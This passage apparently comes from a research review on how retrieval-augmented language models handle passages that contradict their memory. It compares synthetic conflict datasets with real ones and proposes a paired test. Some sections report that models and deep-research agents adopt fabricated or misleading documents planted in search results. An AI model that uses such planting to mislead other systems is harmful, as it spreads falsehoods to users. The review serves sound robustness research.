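In most of these experiments, the share and the number of false passages rise together. Comparing one false passage in five with two in ten would keep the share constant, and comparing it with one in ten would keep the number constant. None of the studies above does this, so either the share or the number could explain their curves.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with about nine web documents each. One experiment tested the effect of the number of opposing documents alone. Naphade gave four models only documents that opposed their closed-book answer, adding them one at a time up to ten. The models changed their answer on 63 to 68 percent of questions, after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 documents. On the rest, even the full set of opposing documents did not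 change the answer. If other models behave like this, the share of changed answers should rise sharply with the first document or two and then level off, as the deep-research curve does.

Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer more often than independent documents did, on 70 to 77 percent of questions, although it took slightly more of them (1.7 to 2.2 on average). A count of false passages can therefore give repetition the same weight as corroboration, as the models apparently do.

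With all the documents for a question in the prompt, the models gave the answer that most of them supported 68 to 73 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the models choose an answer because most documents support it, because Naphade also found that adding the documents changed only 10 to 22 percent of their answers. In much of the agreement, the models must have already given the majority answer without the documents.

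*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates AI agents searching an artificial web and varies how many of the ten search results are fabricated. Agents accepted the fabricated claim 88.1 percent of the time with one fabricated result and at least 98 percent of the time with five or more. Because the total is always ten, the share and number of fabricated results again change together, but one fabricated result, a 10 percent share, was enough to produce most of the effect.

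#### Order and timing

Studies disagree on how the order of passages affects a model's answers. Naphade found that models give more weight to the documents they see first. But Su and colleagues found with ConflictBank that larger models favour later evidence, according to the summary in *MillStone* (2025). The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so neither result necessarily applies to a new system. Yigit-Sert shuffled the passages to keep order from distorting the comparison. FiD encodes its passages separately, so their order should matter less than it does in a single prompt.

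The position of a misleading document in the search results had almost no effect on how often the deep-research systems adopted it. Zhu and colleagues report adoption rates of 66.2 percent at the top of the list, 64.5 percent at the bottom and 65.5 percent when the documents kept their natural positions. Timing mattered much more, with a rate of 40.5 percent when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5 percent when they appeared in the last one before the system wrote its report. The researchers suggest that later searches give a system a chance to replace early false evidence.

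#### The kind of false passage

Changing the documents' apparent source had a larger effect than adding two or three copies. In the same study, the adoption rate was 61.0 percent for documents from prestigious institutions and 46.2 percent for those from low-status sources. It was also 61.0 percent for documents written like research papers, compared with 37.5 percent for social media posts making the same claim. Going from one document to three added about six percentage points. In the simulated web, acceptance ranged from about 97 percent at one end of a plausibility scale to about 70 percent at the other.

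The type of edit matters as well. Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say that the team did not win. Even with every sentence containing the answer negated, FiD still gave the original answer ("1995" in this example) 71 percent of the time. In Fasolino's test, the model repeated planted names and numbers in 15 percent of answers but planted negations in only 1 percent. Negating every passage and swapping every name would both count as altering 100 percent of the context, but FiD kept its original answer in most cases after negation and in almost none after name swaps.

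## How well synthetic conflicts stand in for real ones

Synthetic conflicts let researchers change one thing at a time, but the results are useful to an operator only if they carry over to real passages. What must carry over depends on how the results are used. An operator forecasting accuracy needs a model to get similar scores on synthetic and real conflicts. Someone choosing between two decoding methods needs only the same method to do better on both, which could happen even if every synthetic score were ten points too high. Researchers trying to train away a weakness need the model to fail for the same reasons on both.

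### Retrieved evidence on fact-checked claims

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared synthetic text with text from web searches. Their dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 real claims that fact-checkers had assessed with 5,490 pieces of evidence. For each claim, the researchers took the fact-checker's summary and up to four other passages from Google and Bing searches. They selected these other passages by splitting the pages into paragraphs and keeping those that a ranking model scored highest. Two crowd workers then judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to settle it.

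About half of the retrieved passages took no clear stance or were insufficient. Synthetic collections mostly lack such passages because their makers write each passage to support a particular answer.

One study compared DRUID with ConflictQA and CounterFact, a collection of short template sentences. The claims in CounterFact are false, for example that Thomas Ong, a citizen of Singapore, is a citizen of Pakistan. Supporting evidence repeats the false claim, and refuting evidence states the correct fact. In ConflictQA, the claim is a model's own answer, and the refuting evidence is a passage that contradicts it.

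Models had to label each claim true or false, or answer "None" if they couldn't tell. Evidence counted as a memory conflict if it contradicted the verdict the model gave without evidence. The table gives the shares for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Evidence | Share in conflict with the model's memory |
|---|---|
| Supporting evidence in CounterFact | 97.41% |
| Refuting evidence in ConflictQA | 71.16% |
| Supporting evidence in DRUID | 58.09% |

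The DRUID figure covers only the supporting evidence. Passages without a clear stance can't conflict with a verdict under this definition, so conflicts can make up at most about half of the retrieved text. Fact-checkers also choose disputed claims, so these figures may not apply to ordinary questions.

#### Measuring how far evidence moves a model

The researchers introduced a measure called accumulated context usage (ACU), which uses the probability of each verdict with and without the evidence. For each verdict t, it divides the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

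ΔP(t) = (P_with − P_without) / (1 − P_without) if the probability rises or stays the same

ΔP(t) = (P_with − P_without) / P_without if it falls

ACU = ⅓ · Σ D(t) · ΔP(t)

D(t) is 1 for the verdict that agrees with the evidence and −1 for the other two, so ACU ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means the model moved away from the evidence, which the researchers call context-repulsion.

Suppose the claim is that the US fought Germany in the First World War, and the evidence is the altered passage about Taiwan, which refutes it. Without the passage, a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6, "False" 0.3 and "None" 0.1. With it, "True" falls to 0.3, "False" rises to 0.6 and "None" stays the same. The scaled changes are −0.5, 0.43 and 0, so ACU is (0.43 + 0.5 − 0)/3 = 0.31. If "True" had instead risen to 0.8 and "False" fallen to 0.1, ACU would be −0.39.

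ACU doesn't show whether the verdict changed. If a model already gave "False" a probability of 0.9 and the evidence raised it to 0.95, halving the other two probabilities, ACU would be 0.5, higher than the 0.31 in the first example, where the model reversed its verdict. An ACU score therefore can't be converted into exact match.

#### What the models did with the evidence

The two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, responded much more to supporting than to refuting evidence in both synthetic collections. Their ACU for refuting evidence was often negative, especially on ConflictQA. On DRUID, they rarely moved away from the evidence, and supporting evidence moved them less than in the synthetic collections. The synthetic tests therefore exaggerated both the models' resistance to refuting evidence and the effect of supporting evidence.

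The ConflictQA result may be partly due to how the dataset was made, since an earlier Llama model generated the claims and ChatGPT wrote some of the passages that support them. The CounterFact result is more surprising because its refuting evidence is true and should agree with what the models learned in training. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble with its artificial sentences, to which they assigned very low probability.

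The models may also have resisted refuting evidence less in DRUID because it often matched their existing answers. The 58 percent conflict rate means that Llama had already rejected most of the claims that came with supporting evidence. If it rejected the refuted claims as often, much of the refuting evidence agreed with its answers. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because repulsion occurred on CounterFact despite such agreement.

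The study covers only two models, which behaved very differently from each other on all three datasets. It also tests claim verification, where a model picks one of three verdicts, while most conflict tests ask for a name or a date. The study found that the models processed CounterFact the same way in both formats, but DRUID has no question-answering version to compare.

### Twenty-seven natural conflicts

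Miao and colleagues found little difference in how often models recognised real and synthetic contradictions between retrieved passages. They took their queries from the logs of retrieval systems at Chinese companies. The logs contained few contradictions, so only 27 of the 309 conflict cases are real. For the other 282, a language model wrote passages that changed a number, date, name or conclusion in the original text.

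On average, 13 models recognised 36.0 percent of the natural conflicts and 32.2 percent of the synthetic ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the researchers conclude that their synthetic conflicts reproduce the difficulty of real ones.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If a model recognises 36 percent of 27 conflicts, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Adding models helps little because all of them are tested on the same 27 cases. The paper's significance test treats the models as the sample, so it concerns how other models might do on these cases. Another 27 natural conflicts could be much easier or harder.

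The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which treats two kinds of data as equivalent if the confidence interval for their difference stays within a chosen margin, in this case 20 points in either direction. With a synthetic score of 32 percent, a true score on natural conflicts anywhere from 12 to 52 percent would fall within that margin. The margin is almost as large as the gap between the best model, which recognised 44.3 percent of all the conflict cases, and the worst, which recognised 18.5 percent.

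The same comparison also measured the share of a response's claims that the passages supported, which was 82.7 percent for natural conflicts and 68.4 percent for synthetic ones. This 14-point difference is highly significant (p < 0.001) but smaller than the margin, so a difference within the margin can still be large.

The result makes a very large gap in conflict recognition less likely, at least for these systems. It doesn't contradict the DRUID study, because noticing that two passages disagree is a different task from following a passage that contradicts memory.

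### Whether the same methods do best

On Natural Questions, when half the questions conflicted, the ranking of CAD and regular decoding reversed between real and synthetic conflicts. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on 11 models, using CounterFact, Natural Questions items with swapped answers, and DRUID. The methods include special prompts, fine-tuning, COIECD, and PH3, which suppresses parts of the model that carry either memorised facts or information from the passage.

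Prompting, fine-tuning and the version of PH3 that favours the passage brought every model that wasn't already perfect to a score near 100 percent on conflicting CounterFact items. They produced no comparable gains on the other two datasets, where they had almost no net effect when averaged over all kinds of passage.

The ranking of model and method combinations also differed between the datasets. One method has the model check the relevance of the passage and the faithfulness of its answer in separate steps. With an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, this method had the highest faithfulness score of any combination on DRUID, 74.3 percent. On CounterFact, the same combination scored 60.3 percent, while the base version of the model with a special prompt scored 100 percent.

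These results are weaker evidence about real conflicts than they seem. The Natural Questions items have swapped answers, so comparing them with CounterFact compares two kinds of synthetic test, the first with longer passages and the second with single sentences. In DRUID, the "conflicting" group includes many insufficient passages for which the right answer is "None". Failing to abstain on those passages is a different error from rejecting a clear contradiction.

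### Whether models fail for the same reasons

The CUB study also measured which model features correlated with following a conflicting passage. The table gives correlations for models with no added method. Memory strength is the probability a model assigns to its top answer without a passage.

| Feature of the model | CounterFact | Natural Questions, swapped | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
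| Memory strength | −0.44 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Models with instruction tuning or strong memory tended to score worse on CounterFact and better on DRUID. The researchers think instruction-tuned models did better on DRUID because they are better at answering "None" when evidence is insufficient. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the answers each dataset requires as to whether its text is real.

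The earlier DRUID study also found that some features of the evidence had different effects in different datasets. On ConflictQA, Llama followed supporting evidence more closely when the evidence shared more words with the claim, but this feature had little effect on DRUID. In both collections, Llama was less faithful to long refuting passages. On DRUID, both models followed refuting evidence more when it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because fact-checkers write directly about the claim. ConflictQA and CounterFact can't be used to test this effect, because their passages don't come from websites.

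#### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun and colleagues gave models the same questions with different passages. The questions came from WikiContradict and another collection of questions with more than one accepted answer. Two passages came from the original data, one agreeing with the model's belief and one contradicting it. GPT-4o wrote a third, implausible passage. In one example given to GPT-4o as a guide, the US Navy adopts the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, about 140 years too early.

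The researchers used these passages in several tasks, and the table shows Qwen2.5-14B's scores on three of them. The copying score is F1, and the other two are accuracy.

| Task | Passage agrees | Existing contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer from memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

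Replacing the existing contradiction with an implausible one barely affected copying, but it lowered accuracy by 29 points when the model had to follow the passage and raised it by 23 points when the model had to ignore it. A synthetic test with implausible passages could therefore understate or overstate this model's accuracy on existing text, depending on the task.

The result for answering from memory held for all six models. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed with it, 33.7 percent with an existing contradiction and 71.8 percent with an implausible one. The result for following the passage was less consistent. Of the five open-weight models, three scored lower with the implausible passage and two scored higher.

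When the prompt contained one passage on each side and the model had to report both answers, all six models scored 2 to 13 points higher if the contradiction was implausible. Tests that use easily recognised falsehoods may therefore overstate how well models report disagreements between ordinary sources.

### Training on synthetic conflicts

If synthetic and real conflicts cause the same failures, training on one should help with the other. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on Natural Questions and two kinds of added data. One had answers swapped by the method of Longpre and colleagues. In the other, the passage was missing or irrelevant, and the model had to answer "unanswerable". The table gives accuracy on 1,365 test questions, scored against the answer in the passage.

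| Training data | Original passages | Swapped passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.34 | 66.81 |
| With swapped answers | 80.73 | 79.63 |
| With unanswerable items | 80.81 | 69.30 |
| With both | 78.32 | 84.98 |

Training on the swapped data raised accuracy on swapped passages by almost 13 points without lowering it on the originals. But the same program made the swaps for training and testing, so the result doesn't show that the gain extends to other kinds of conflict. The model trained on both additions did better on swapped passages than on originals, and the researchers suspect it may have learned to recognise slightly unnatural text.

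They also trained a version to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. The memory answer shouldn't depend on the passage, yet it was correct 31.1 percent of the time with no passage and 44.7 percent with a passage in which the answer had been swapped. The researchers suggest the model used hints in the passage. In one of their training examples, "Brazil" replaces "Ukraine", but the passage still lists Poland, Romania, Belarus and Ukraine's other neighbours. A page whose author had made a real mistake might not contain such clues.

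Hong and colleagues tested whether training carries over from one kind of synthetic passage to another. They trained one detector on swapped passages from Natural Questions, one on passages written by a language model, and one on both, then measured how well FiD answered questions with each kind of passage. FiD did well on both kinds only with the detector trained on both. The detector trained on swapped passages also helped with swapped passages for TriviaQA, a different set of questions, so its training carried over to new questions but not fully to a new way of making false passages.

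The survey *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) cites a warning from Chen and colleagues that training on altered passages doesn't easily generalise to other ways of creating conflicts. If training carries over only partly between synthetic methods, an operator shouldn't assume it will carry over to real contradictions.

### What else differs between the tests

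Most comparisons of synthetic and real conflicts change several other things at the same time:

- **Truth of the passage.** Kortukov and colleagues found low retention rates with true passages that corrected the model, while swapped passages are usually false.
- **Question population.** Closed-book failure and entity substitution select different kinds of question. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* has 1,734 partly synthetic items and 4,047 that keep their original text. Its misinformation items have generated evidence, while several other types come from existing collections unchanged. A difference in scores between these types could come from the kind of conflict or from the origin of the text.
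- **Answer format.** A verdict, a copied name and a report of two conflicting answers test different abilities. The scorer can also treat them differently. Sun and colleagues describe a model that faithfully repeated a passage recommending motor oil for toothache. The gold answer was simply that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the response incorrect because the advice was harmful. Real passages would probably cause fewer errors of this kind.
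- **Passage length.** CounterFact has single sentences, while DRUID has much longer passages with more hedging. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a contradictory passage made models rely on it more, even though this added no information. Longer passages may also contain irrelevant material. In tests of 15 systems, Shaier and colleagues found that conflict combined with distracting text could reduce performance by up to 96 percent.
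- **Model generation.** Results from different years come from different models, and old data can be a problem too. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) notes that the "memory" answers in its ConflictQA data came from GPT-4 when the dataset was made and might not match those of newer models. The study therefore questions each model five times without the contrary evidence and keeps only items that pass an accuracy check.

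*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) controls for some of these differences by pairing each synthetic conflict with a version that has the same question and number of passages but no conflict. It also studies conflicts that arise naturally while models search the web and use tools, but these come from different and harder tasks. The study can therefore isolate the effect of a synthetic conflict, but not the difference between synthetic and natural conflicts.

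### A paired test

A better test would start with questions on which two real pages disagree, one correctly and one incorrectly. One of the search results for season 5 of *Prison Break* gave the right release date, 4 April 2017, and another gave 30 May. Researchers could exchange the two dates to make four versions:

| | Answer in the passage: 4 April | Answer in the passage: 30 May |
|---|---|---|
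| Page that gave 4 April | Original | Edited |
| Page that gave 30 May | Edited | Original |

If a model consistently answers 4 April from memory, the two passages in the right-hand column contradict that answer. One is real and the other synthetic, but the question and the false answer are the same. The left-hand column shows how well the model reads each page without a conflict, and can be used to correct for differences in length and difficulty.

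For a model that consistently answers 30 May, the conflicts are in the left-hand column, and both passages correct its error. With enough questions of each kind, researchers could separate the effect of a passage's truth from the effect of editing it. They would need to collect fresh closed-book answers from every model and use the same prompt and scoring rule throughout. Another version could change only the form of the date, from "4 April" to "April 4", to measure any harm from editing alone.

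The main difficulty would be finding enough questions. If the real and edited passages led to different outcomes on a fifth of the questions, detecting a gap of five percentage points with 80 percent probability would take about 620 questions, more than twice as many as in WikiContradict. Outdated pages could supply many of them, since an old page that names the previous World Cup winners is a real source with a wrong answer. Researchers would have to avoid pages whose other details reveal their age, because swapping the answers would leave those details in place.

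The same items could test all three ways in which synthetic conflicts might stand in for real ones. Researchers could compare average scores on the real and edited conflicts, and run several decoding methods on every version to see whether their ranking changes. To test for shared causes, they could check whether a model fails on the same questions in both versions, since equal averages could come from failures on different questions.
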